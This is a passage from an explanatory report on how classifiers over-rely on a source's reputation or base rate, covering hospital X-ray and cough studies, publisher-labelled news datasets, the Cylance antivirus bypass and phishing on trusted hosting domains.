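| 0.9 | 8.3% | 17% | 63% | 10% ± 2.7 |

Faster forgetting makes the scores of honest sources noisier, because each rests on fewer dealings. It also limits how low a score can go. With a factor of 0.99, no source's estimated risk can fall below about 1%, although the supplier's routine messages carry a risk of 0.01%. Forgetting also erases bad conduct. After the ten harmful dealings, another 100 clean ones bring the estimate back down from 10% to 4.4%.

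None of this helps if the harms go unrecorded. If one in every 1,000 messages is checked at random, there is a 99% chance that ten harmful messages will all go unchecked. If unchecked messages count as clean, each unchecked attack improves the account's record. Forgetting past records also failed to stop the runaway feedback in Ensign and colleagues' model. Each recorded crime had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, but the officer still ended up visiting only one area.

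### When attackers respond to the policy

Unlike a disease, fraudsters and other attackers can choose their route according to how closely each one is checked. If a good record lowers scrutiny, they have a reason to build, buy or steal one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Among other things, Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to feedback from expensive transactions, so that a string of trivial sales would do less to support a large one.

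Taking over a trusted account is worthwhile for an attacker when the added chance of success is worth more than the takeover costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful payment fraud is worth $50,000 and taking over a supplier's account costs $5,000. If the filter stops 90% of frauds from unknown senders but only 50% from trusted ones, using the account raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is worth $20,000. With these figures, the takeover is profitable whenever the gap in detection exceeds 10 points. A company that measured a low base rate of fraud among trusted senders while it checked everyone equally cannot assume that the rate will stay low once it relaxes its checks on them.

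The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has similarly argued that concentrating police on some areas may reduce crime there but increase it in the areas they watch less (summarised in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, went further and claimed that screening by profile can be worse than checking people at random. They studied a system that selected US airline passengers for closer inspection. In their example, an airport can closely inspect 8% of passengers, either choosing them all at random or choosing 6% by profile and 2% at random. Close inspection stops 75% of attackers, and ordinary screening stops 25%. Random selection then stops 29% of attackers, while the mixed system stops only 26% of attackers whom the profile rates as low risk.

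The profile does better only if it singles out more than 6% of the attackers who actually turn up. Almost any useful profile would do this if attackers were a random sample of dangerous people. But passengers can tell when staff have singled them out, so an organised group can learn which of its members the profile rates as low-risk and send one of them. A profile can therefore be accurate for people in general and still perform badly on the person the group sends.

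In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) examined the assumptions behind this argument. The group must be large enough to include someone the profile rates as low-risk, members' ratings must be independent of one another, and ratings must stay the same between the test and the attack. The argument also ignores deterrence. In their counterexample, a lone attacker will go ahead only with at least a 25% chance of success. Ordinary screening stops 20% of attacks, close inspection stops 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting the attacker for close inspection. Without testing the system, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 41% of the time. With testing, the attacker gives up in the 60% of cases where the profile selects them and succeeds 80% of the time in the rest, which lowers the overall chance of a successful attack to 32%.

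That reversal depends on the size of the group. If the group has two members with independent ratings and the other figures stay the same, the profile has a 64% chance of trusting at least one of them, and the overall chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar reversals are possible for larger groups, but these would need different figures. Criminals who send fraudulent email can probably try many accounts at little cost, so Chakrabarti and Strauss's assumptions may be easier to meet in email fraud than at an airport.

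Both papers favour better screening for everyone. Martonosi and Barnett roughly estimated that ordinary screening stops 20% of attackers, close inspection stops 50%, and the profile selects half of all attackers for close inspection, for an overall rate of 35%. Making both levels of screening five percentage points more effective would raise that rate to 40%. Making the profile select five percentage points more of the attackers would raise it only to 36.5%, and would not help stop an attacker whom the profile still trusts.

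## Studies of observed data: hospitals, countries and news publishers

Large collections of chest X-rays, cough recordings and news articles often label each item with its source. Researchers have used these collections to check whether classifiers learn each source's rate of disease or falsehood, and how well those classifiers work on sources missing from the training data.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

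In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that read X-rays work at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training images. They knew of no earlier test of this. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, where the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% (Mount Sinai), 1.2% (the NIH Clinical Center) and 1.0% (a network in Indiana). They trained networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and measured the AUC on images held out from training.

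| Training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None: rank by hospital alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but this large gain came from comparing patients at different hospitals. On Mount Sinai's images alone, it did no better than the network trained only there (0.805 against 0.802), and on the NIH's it did slightly worse than the network trained only there (0.733 against 0.750). A rule that ignored the images and ranked every patient at Mount Sinai above every patient at the NIH had an AUC of 0.861.

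AUC measures how often a network ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it, across all such pairs. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. So in 74% of pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH, and recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. The published AUCs imply that the pooled network got at least 97% of these pairs right. Less than 2% of pairs had an NIH patient with pneumonia and a Mount Sinai patient without it. A network that got every one of these conflict cases wrong would lose less than 0.02 of AUC.

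A screening threshold can hide the same problem. Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set. The NIH supplied only about one in twelve of the pooled set's pneumonia cases, so a network could miss more than half of the NIH's cases and still meet the target.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

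A network trained at a single hospital can learn a source prior too. Among portable scans at Mount Sinai, pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network identified which of the two each scan came from without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

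The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, where all the patients came from one source, so the score no longer included easy comparisons between patients from different hospitals. The pooled network still had the highest AUC of the three there, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The fall shows that 0.931 overstated how well the network could recognise pneumonia, but it does not show that pooling the hospitals made the network worse.

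The study also does not isolate prevalence as the cause, because the hospitals differed in other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, against 47 at the NIH. Most of its scans were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the labelling software counted a scan as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

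### Changing only the prevalence

To test the effect of prevalence itself, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts from the NIH and Mount Sinai data. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, the same for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems. The table's AUC for ranking patients by hospital system alone is calculated from the prevalences.

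| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC by hospital alone | AUC of network, both hospitals | AUC of network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the gap in prevalence widened in either direction, its AUC rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

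These results support a causal reading because the researchers chose the prevalences themselves. Every cohort included Mount Sinai's older patients, its scanners and its labelling software, so none of these can alone explain why the cohorts' networks performed differently. The last two rows also rule out an explanation specific to Mount Sinai, because they show the same pattern with the NIH as the high-risk hospital.

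The Indiana column also shows a problem that the natural comparison could not. If a network had assigned the wrong base rate to Indiana and shifted every score there by the same amount, its AUC there would not have changed. The fall from 0.732 to 0.641 suggests that the network either ranked Indiana patients partly by features associated with a hospital, or had learned less about pneumonia because the hospital predicted it so well.

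The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain at the training hospitals. With 39 cases, the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap, and the reported significance tests compare each network's result in Indiana with its own result at the training hospitals, not with the balanced network's result in Indiana. Changing the prevalence also changed where the examples of pneumonia came from. In the first row, 99% of them came from Mount Sinai, which had looser labels. That may be why the networks in the first two rows did worse in Indiana than those in the last two.

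Base rates learned at one hospital also produced badly scaled scores at another. If predicted and observed risks agree, a line relating them has a slope of 1. Across the study's comparisons, the slope ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group in its training data, but this does not guarantee calibration for other groups.

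### Tuberculosis and the country of a cough

Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, found a similar pattern in classifiers that detect tuberculosis from coughs. They used CODA, a collection of coughs that health researchers recorded on smartphones in seven countries for a public competition. They selected three of these countries for training and testing. The share of participants with tuberculosis was 16% in Tanzania, 40% in Vietnam and 48% in Madagascar. The health researchers used a different phone model in each of the three, so a classifier could identify the country from the way the phone made the recording sound.

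They closely reproduced the competition's best entry and compared its average score in each country with that country's disease rate. Among people without tuberculosis, the average score rose 1.20 percentage points for each one-point rise in the disease rate. The R-squared, the share of the variation between countries that a straight line accounts for, was 0.95. Among people with tuberculosis, the slope was 1.30 and the R-squared 0.89. At a slope of 1.20, someone without the disease would score about 38 points higher in Madagascar than in Tanzania.

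The slope can be above 1 because the researchers balanced the training data so that half of the coughs came from people with tuberculosis. This raised the tuberculosis rate in every country's training data and widened the gaps between countries. A classifier that used only the country would then have a slope of about 1.16 across these three countries, close to what Zhang and colleagues found.

The R-squared deserves less weight than the slope. If the line was fitted to only three countries, an R-squared of 0.95 or more would arise by chance about one time in seven.

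The classifier's score should depend somewhat on the country, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But inferring the local disease rate from how a phone's recordings sound causes problems. If a clinic in Madagascar buys the model of phone used in Tanzania, its patients' scores may fall although their risk has not. With a single threshold for all countries, the classifier would also clear nearly everyone from a low-rate country, including people who have the disease. And a doctor who adjusts the score for the local rate would count that rate twice.

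A more cautious set-up reduced the slope to 0.33 both for people with tuberculosis and for people without it, which cuts the gap between Madagascar and Tanzania to about 11 points. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the new set-up used a different network, discarded sound above 8,000 Hz instead of 15,000 Hz, cut away the sound around each cough, and balanced the training data by country as well as by disease. Any of these changes could have weakened the link. The new scores were also less extreme, which lowers the slope even if country matters just as much relative to other factors. The R-squared remained at 0.75 for people without tuberculosis and 0.84 for those with it.

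Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the recording device using data from Zambia, where researchers had often recorded the same person on several devices at once. A classifier trained on one device generally did worse on the others. Because the patients were largely the same, differences in patients or disease rates cannot explain the drop. The experiment shows that the device affects the score, but it can't establish that the classifier had linked devices to disease rates, because those rates barely differed between devices in Zambia.

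A simpler model trained on Zambian patients' age, symptoms and medical history had an AUC of 0.75 in Zambia and 0.66 on CODA. The AUC of the best audio network trained in Zambia fell further, from 0.76 to 0.58. Populations differed for both models, so the audio network's larger drop suggests that something about the recordings contributed to it.

### When good care makes a group look safe

A group's recorded risk can be low because people have treated it as high-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

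In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died at a lower rate than average because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk because the patients in them received intensive care. If the hospital admits only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it sends the asthma patients home, and their risk rises to 20%.

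The cause here differs from that in the X-ray and cough studies, because asthma is a medical fact about the patient, not a trace of the equipment, and the model has not applied one hospital's base rate to another. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would only confirm its score. Adding more hospitals would not reveal the mistake if they all treat asthma as urgent. A payment filter could make the same mistake about a supplier with no record of losses, if the losses were prevented by staff who always confirm its bank-details requests by phone.

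The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they could have corrected that too. But they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had thought to look for, such as a low risk score for pregnant women who had received extra care.

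Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model, which can show each feature's effect as a graph, on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It too associated asthma with lower risk, and it gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

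An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting it only stops asthma from counting directly. The expert cannot estimate the correct value from the records, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. If someone removes the feature and retrains the model, related features such as wheezing may take over part of its effect.

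The case is a near miss, since nobody used the neural networks to decide which patients to send home. It shows that a real dataset can contain this error, but not how many patients similar errors have harmed.

### Labels copied from the publisher

When a news dataset gives every article its publisher's rating, a classifier cannot learn from it which articles are exceptions to that rating. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. They judged the article reliable and very similar to what the BBC and other highly rated sites published that day. The dataset labelled it "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* had a low rating for factual reporting.

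False reports from well-regarded publishers get the opposite treatment. Suppose a reputable publisher's 1,000 articles include 30 false ones, and all 1,000 are labeled "reliable". By these labels, a classifier that flagged only those 30 would be 97% accurate, while one that passed everything would be 100% accurate. Training also favors passing the false articles. Under log loss, giving one of them a risk of 90% adds 2.3 to the loss, while giving it a risk of 1% adds only 0.01. Training on more articles labeled this way would strengthen the classifier's tendency to pass false ones.

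It is hard to say how common such exceptions are. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) used models to match medical articles to claims that fact-checkers had assessed. For articles from reliable sources, the models labelled 17% of the matches false and 20% true, and gave the rest neither label. The 17% does not measure the share of reliable publishers' articles that were false, because fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful claims, most articles matched no claim, and the models made mistakes.

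*The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (Torabi Asr and Taboada, 2018) took a classifier trained on publishers' reputations and tested it on articles that people had checked individually. The training data came from a collection of about 20,000 articles from eight sources. Every article took its source's label, which was trusted news, satire, hoax or propaganda. On articles from new websites, also labelled by source, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right, and its maximum is 1.

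The first set of individually checked articles contained 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, which experts had rated for BuzzFeed. Although 79% were mostly true, the classifier's most common verdict in every category was "hoax". It called a negligibly larger share of the mostly true articles "trusted" than of the mostly false ones.

The classifier's "hoax" and "propaganda" verdicts matched false articles more closely in a set of 145 articles that had spread claims assessed by the fact-checking site Snopes. These articles covered many topics, so the classifier could pick out subjects and language typical of suspicious websites. Those cues helped much less in the election set, where every article was about the same subject. The classifier also did poorly on a set of satirical and genuine articles with matching topics.

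The verdicts were correlated with the checked labels in every test set, so a publisher's reputation carries some information about its articles, but not enough to judge most of them individually. Many of the errors on the election articles were false alarms, which are the opposite of trusting a source too far. The Snopes set contained only 49 false or mostly false articles, too few to estimate precisely how often false articles pass because they read like trusted news.

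### Tests on unseen publishers

If a classifier has learned to recognise publishers, it should do worse on publishers missing from its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a dataset that gives each article its publisher's label, where guessing would be 50% accurate. A language model that read headlines and articles was 96.9% accurate when it had trained on other articles from the same websites, but only 80.4% accurate on new websites. The same type of model fell from 85.2% to 70.4% when it read only headlines, and a simple word-counting model fell from 77.5% to 67.2%. The full-text model's accuracy on new websites had a standard deviation of 12 points across five choices of held-out websites.

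The gap is even wider when one class comes from a single publisher. In ISOT, a popular dataset, all the real news comes from Reuters and the fake news comes from many websites. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026), a model trained on ISOT reached an F1 of 0.999 on other ISOT articles, but only 0.354 and 0.224 on two other datasets. Three-quarters of the articles in the second of these were real, and the model was 28.5% accurate, about what it would achieve by labelling almost everything fake. It had apparently learned to recognise Reuters articles and label everything else fake. It might therefore label a false story written in Reuters' style as real, but this test did not measure that.

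Training a model on more publishers reduces how much worse it performs on unfamiliar ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers and masked text in which publishers referred to themselves. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) fell from 0.48 on familiar publishers to 0.37 on unseen ones. When they trained it on only the most prolific publisher in each class, the gap grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5, although the model still had hundreds of thousands of articles to learn from.

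Verhoeven and colleagues also checked whether their model relied on publishers' identities. When they trained it to name the publisher instead, the coefficient was 0.18, so recognising individual publishers cannot fully explain its performance. It may have learned broader groupings of publishers, since its coefficient fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they trained it without right-leaning publishers and tested it on those publishers. In all these tests it did much worse on unreliable articles than on reliable ones, largely because it missed many of the unreliable ones.

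Copied labels can still be useful if they come from enough publishers. Kishi and colleagues trained a model on a dataset with publisher-level ratings for hundreds of news sources. Their model scored 0.671 and 0.600 on the two datasets where the ISOT model had scored 0.354 and 0.224. Adding the same data to smaller training sets raised F1 on other datasets by 27 points on average, and lowered it by less than one point on the original datasets.

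But a test on unseen publishers does not show whether a classifier can spot exceptions. In the studies by Zhou and Verhoeven, each test article also inherited its publisher's label, so a classifier that catches a false article from an unfamiliar but reputable publisher is marked wrong. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) warns more generally that comparing verdicts with a dataset's labels can lead to invalid conclusions about leading generative models.

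Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, tested the influence of the source more directly. They trained classifiers to label articles as left, centre or right, giving each training article its publisher's label. They then added one sentence typical of another publisher to the start of an article, such as *Politico*'s "You can unsubscribe at any time." These sentences had no bearing on the article's politics, but they often changed the classifier's label. For the two classifiers most affected, the label changed in 57% and 62% of cases on average. These averages cover only the more effective sentences, so a typical sentence would have less influence. The classifiers also judged political leaning, not truth or harm.

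### What observational comparisons leave open

A classifier may do worse at a new hospital because it relied on a source prior, because the patients have milder disease, or because the doctors label scans differently. All three can differ between hospitals at once, so comparing hospitals alone can't show which one caused the errors. To attribute an error to the source, researchers have to vary the source information and keep everything else as constant as possible, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence and Chun and colleagues with single sentences.

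A source can affect the score without having too much influence. Testing whether a network gave the hospital too much weight would require comparing the network's scores with observed outcomes among patients who had similar signs of disease at each hospital. A difference in AUC between hospitals cannot provide that comparison.

The most direct measure would be the share of harmful items from low-risk sources that a classifier passes, but such items are rare by definition. Estimating a miss rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 harmful items. At Indiana's prevalence of 1%, finding that many would require labelling about 10,000 scans, but Indiana supplied 3,807. For the supplier's account in the earlier example, with a base rate of 0.21%, it would require labelling about 46,000 messages, each checked by someone who did not rely on the sender's reputation.

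## Security cases: malware and phishing that carried trusted signs

Conflict cases are rare in hospital and news data, where they arise by accident. In security, attackers create them on purpose, because a harmful file or web page that resembles something trusted is more likely to get through. Security data therefore contain many harmful items with trusted signs, but seldom show how many harmless items had the same signs.

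### Malware that resembled a game

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced a flaw in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. The product appeared to give special treatment to files associated with a popular video game. Known malware that carried features of the game could pass as safe, although its malicious code still worked.

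SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight's bypass worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files, which included well-known malware such as Dridex, Emotet and Zeus. The CERT Coordination Center, a US group that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives Skylight's rate as about 85% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and the rate in the vendor's internal tests as 50%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies' results, since the margin of error for 384 files is about four percentage points. The companies may have tested different malware or altered it differently.

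BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The product also had defences that watched memory and scripts, so it might still have stopped a misclassified file later, but the published rates do not measure this. The company added checks for tampering, made the model detect features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

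The company then asked SE Labs, a testing firm, to try the same techniques and some others on the updated product. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product caught every altered file, but the announcement does not give the number of files. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection in similar ways. It based this on attacks against image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether files are harder to manipulate than images.

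The fault has two possible explanations. The analyst firm KuppingerCole reported that Skylight had found a second model, supposedly added to whitelist software such as popular games because the main model raised too many false alarms. If so, the main model may have classified the malware correctly before the second model overrode the result. Alternatively, the network may have learned to treat the game's features as strong evidence of safety because almost no malware in the training data contained them. BlackBerry Cylance's remark that features could become "proportionally overweight" fits this explanation better. The CERT Coordination Center mentioned a design meant to whitelist software but also called the fault a common weakness of machine learning, so its account fits both explanations.

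The success rates are weak evidence that the game's features lowered the score rather than triggering an absolute override. An override, like an allow-list, would have passed every file that triggered it. If the features only lowered the score, the product would still have caught the files with the strongest signs of malware, which fits success rates of 50% to 85%. But an override could also fit those rates, because a second model might have failed to recognise the game's features in some files. The public record does not settle which mechanism the product used. The answer affects the repair, because designers can remove an override without touching the main model but must change that model to correct a learned weight.

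Either way, the features stopped being good evidence of safety once attackers could add them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one harmless file in 1,000 has the game's features, and one malicious file in a million. The likelihood ratio of malicious to harmless is 0.001, so the features are strong evidence of safety. If attackers then add them to one malicious file in 100, the ratio becomes 10, and the same features are a warning sign. A monotone classifier would prevent the trick by design, because adding content to a file could never lower its maliciousness score.

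### Phishing on domains with a good record

Phishing pages imitate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or payment details. An attacker can put the page on a newly registered domain, a hacked website, or a free hosting service that places customers' pages under its own domain. In the last two cases, the domain may have a good record, but that record comes from other people's pages. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) note in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that businesses implicitly trust any address under domains such as windows.net and pages.dev. These businesses over-generalise by applying the whole domain's base rate to pages from accounts that nobody has checked.

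Estimates of how much phishing uses hosting services vary widely. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 4,251,720 phishing attacks in the year to April 2026, of which 432,990, or 10%, used services that give customers an address under the provider's domain. Both numbers had more than doubled in a year, so the share barely changed. Two years earlier it was 24%, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024). Strutt and Piscitello attribute most of the later fall to a decline in phishing on Google's Blogspot. From May to July 2026, the share was 7%, according to the Cybercrime Information Center.

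Erfan (2026), in *Leveraging Metadata to Detect Phishing Where It Spreads*, found a much higher figure, with 59% of the phishing addresses that three feeds reported between October 2023 and October 2024 on known third-party platforms. Erfan counted addresses instead of attacks, and included file-sharing sites and link shorteners. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, found that the most common domains in phishing addresses from August 2025 often belonged to legitimate hosts such as Vercel and Blogspot. That ranking is weak evidence of the overall share, because many attackers use the same host, while each domain they register may carry only a few pages.

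Hacked websites are harder to count because researchers usually infer the break-in. The Cybercrime Information Center classes 74% of the 3.1 million domains reported for phishing in the year to April 2026 as maliciously registered. Strutt and Piscitello treat the remaining 26% as compromised because they were not found to be malicious. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) classify 10.7% of 1.52 million domains first seen between January and May 2026 as compromised. Their data cover malware and other abuse as well as phishing. They counted a domain as compromised if it was at least three years old when first detected or among the 500,000 most popular.

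When the first rule fails to detect a malicious registration, it counts the domain as a hacked site. The second rule misses most hacked sites that are less than three years old, and these are common. In *COMAR*, Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues collected records of 18,810 hacked websites and found that attackers had broken into about 32% of them within a year of registration. Mashood and Nabeel also included only domains that at least five security tools had flagged, so they may have left out hacked sites whose good records kept the tools from flagging them.

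### Detection rates and delays

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) provides the most direct comparison of detection rates, using data from November 2022 to May 2023. The researchers found links in Twitter and Facebook posts to 31,405 phishing pages made with free website builders, and compared these pages with the same number of self-hosted phishing pages, which have their own domains. They recorded whether blocklists, the social media platforms and the hosting companies acted against each page, and how quickly. The median times cover only the pages that each blocklist, platform or hosting company caught.

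| Who acted | Free builders: share caught | Free builders: median time | Self-hosted: share caught | Self-hosted: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 6 h 1 min | 74.2% | 51 min |
| eCrimeX | 32.9% | 8 h 54 min | 47.9% | 4 h 26 min |
| OpenPhish | 11.7% | 13 h 20 min | 30.5% | 2 h 21 min |
| PhishTank | 4.1% | 7 h 11 min | 17.4% | 2 h 30 min |
| Social media platform | 23.1% | 10 h 25 min | 50.9% | 3 h 41 min |
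| Hosting company | 29.4% | 9 h 43 min | 77.5% | 3 h 47 min |

Every row shows fewer and slower detections on the free builders, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper's separate Google Safe Browsing rates for each builder imply an overall rate of about 45%, not 18%. The researchers also found the self-hosted pages with a general phishing detector and the others with a version adapted to free builders. The general detector may have picked out the more obvious self-hosted attacks, which blocklists would also catch more easily.

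Misplaced trust is only one possible cause of the gap. A blocklist's operator can block an attacker's domain with one entry, but blocking weebly.com would also block Weebly's honest customers, so the operator has to find the phishing pages there one by one. Google Safe Browsing caught 68% of the phishing pages on 000webhost, 17% on Microsoft's SharePoint and 11% on WordPress. These rates are consistent with trust in familiar names lowering detection, but it also caught only 13% on hpage, a much less popular service, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

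More recent figures for hacked sites are a poor measure of blocklisting delay. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 phishing domains reported between July 2021 and October 2024. Malicious registrations reached a blocklist after a median of 16.3 days, and compromised domains after 86 days. Both periods start at registration, so a five-year-old site that is blocklisted within an hour of being hacked counts as a five-year delay.

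Half of the domains that the researchers labeled compromised were on a blocklist within about three months of registration, but only 12% of the hacked sites in Maroofi and colleagues' records had been hacked that early. Many of the domains labeled compromised were therefore probably malicious registrations that the researchers' rules had missed, so the true share of hacked sites was probably below the reported 34%.

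### COMAR: two reference groups in place of one

A blocklist that treats every domain with a phishing page alike combines domains that attackers registered with legitimate sites that they hacked. Almost every page on an attacker's own domain may be harmful, while a hacked site may have one harmful page among hundreds of harmless ones. In the phishing sample that Maroofi and colleagues labelled by hand, 58% of domains were malicious registrations and 42% were compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the other pages on the malicious domains are harmful, and 2% of those on the hacked sites. A filter that uses one rate for both groups would give any further page on these domains a risk of about 56%, which is far too low for the malicious domains and far too high for the hacked sites.

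The COMAR classifier separates the two groups. It takes addresses from blocklists, visits each domain's homepage and collects public information about the domain. From this it calculates 38 features, such as the domain's age, the number of links between its pages and the amount of text on its homepage. The researchers trained it on 1,321 phishing domains and, separately, on 1,008 domains used for malware.

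COMAR was 97% accurate on the phishing domains. A simpler rule, which labeled a domain malicious if it was blocklisted within three months of registration or had a famous brand in its name, was 85% accurate. This rule misclassified 27% of the malicious registrations as hacked sites. Most of these were older domains without a brand name.

COMAR's strongest features reflected how much work had gone into a website, such as its internal links and the software used to build it, while age mattered less. When the researchers removed the features based on a site's content, the error rate rose to as much as 16% for phishing and 30% for malware. COMAR can fail when an attacker replaces the homepage of a hacked site, because this removes the evidence of honest work. An attacker can also inherit part of a domain's record by registering it after its honest owner lets it expire. The researchers found only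 seven such domains, and COMAR classified six correctly. They expected it to do worse if attackers also copied the old website.

The distinction helps people choose a remedy. A registry can shut down a domain that an attacker registered, while the owner of a hacked site needs to remove the harmful page and repair the security hole. But COMAR starts with addresses that are already on a blocklist, so it does not decide whether a page is phishing and can't catch one that a filter passed because of the domain's good record. It also excludes free hosting services, where the gap in detection is best documented.

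Erfan added third-party platforms as another group. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 for attackers' domains and 0.99 for third-party platforms, but only 0.75 for compromised sites. Compromised sites were rare in the labelled data, so mislabelling even a few sites from the larger groups as compromised could greatly reduce precision for that class, and therefore its F1 score. *INFERMAL* (2025) notes that current phishing detection often puts attackers' domains and compromised ones on the same blocklist.

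### Hijacked accounts and software packages

A hijacked account raises the same problem as a hacked website, since the account's record describes its owner but someone else sends the new message. APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, reports that criminals use hijacked accounts to launch further phishing campaigns, but gives no frequency. It also reports that Fortra, a member company, saw 25% fewer email frauds seeking wire transfers in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Such totals usually count hijacked and imitated accounts together, as the FBI's figure for business email compromise does. A filter can catch many imitations by checking the sender's address, but a message from a hijacked account passes that check.

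Software packages can go wrong in the same way. If a criminal takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a new version, hundreds of clean earlier releases are weak evidence about the code in this one. A useful count would give the numbers of harmful and harmless releases from established maintainers, ideally with separate figures for releases that followed a new login or a change of maintainer.

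### How often the good record was right

Attack reports rarely include harmless items. All 384 files in Skylight's test were malicious, so its success rate does not show how many harmless programs the whitelist had correctly cleared. Skylight also tested only one product, which it says it chose for practical reasons, and a failed attempt would probably have attracted little attention. The case shows that attackers could exploit the fault, but not how often antivirus software in general fails.

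Phishing counts have a similar gap. They give the share of phishing pages that are on hosting services, but a filter needs the share of pages on those services that are phishing. If 10% of phishing pages and 1% of harmless pages are on such services, being on one multiplies a page's odds of being phishing by ten. If the harmless share is 20% instead, it halves those odds.

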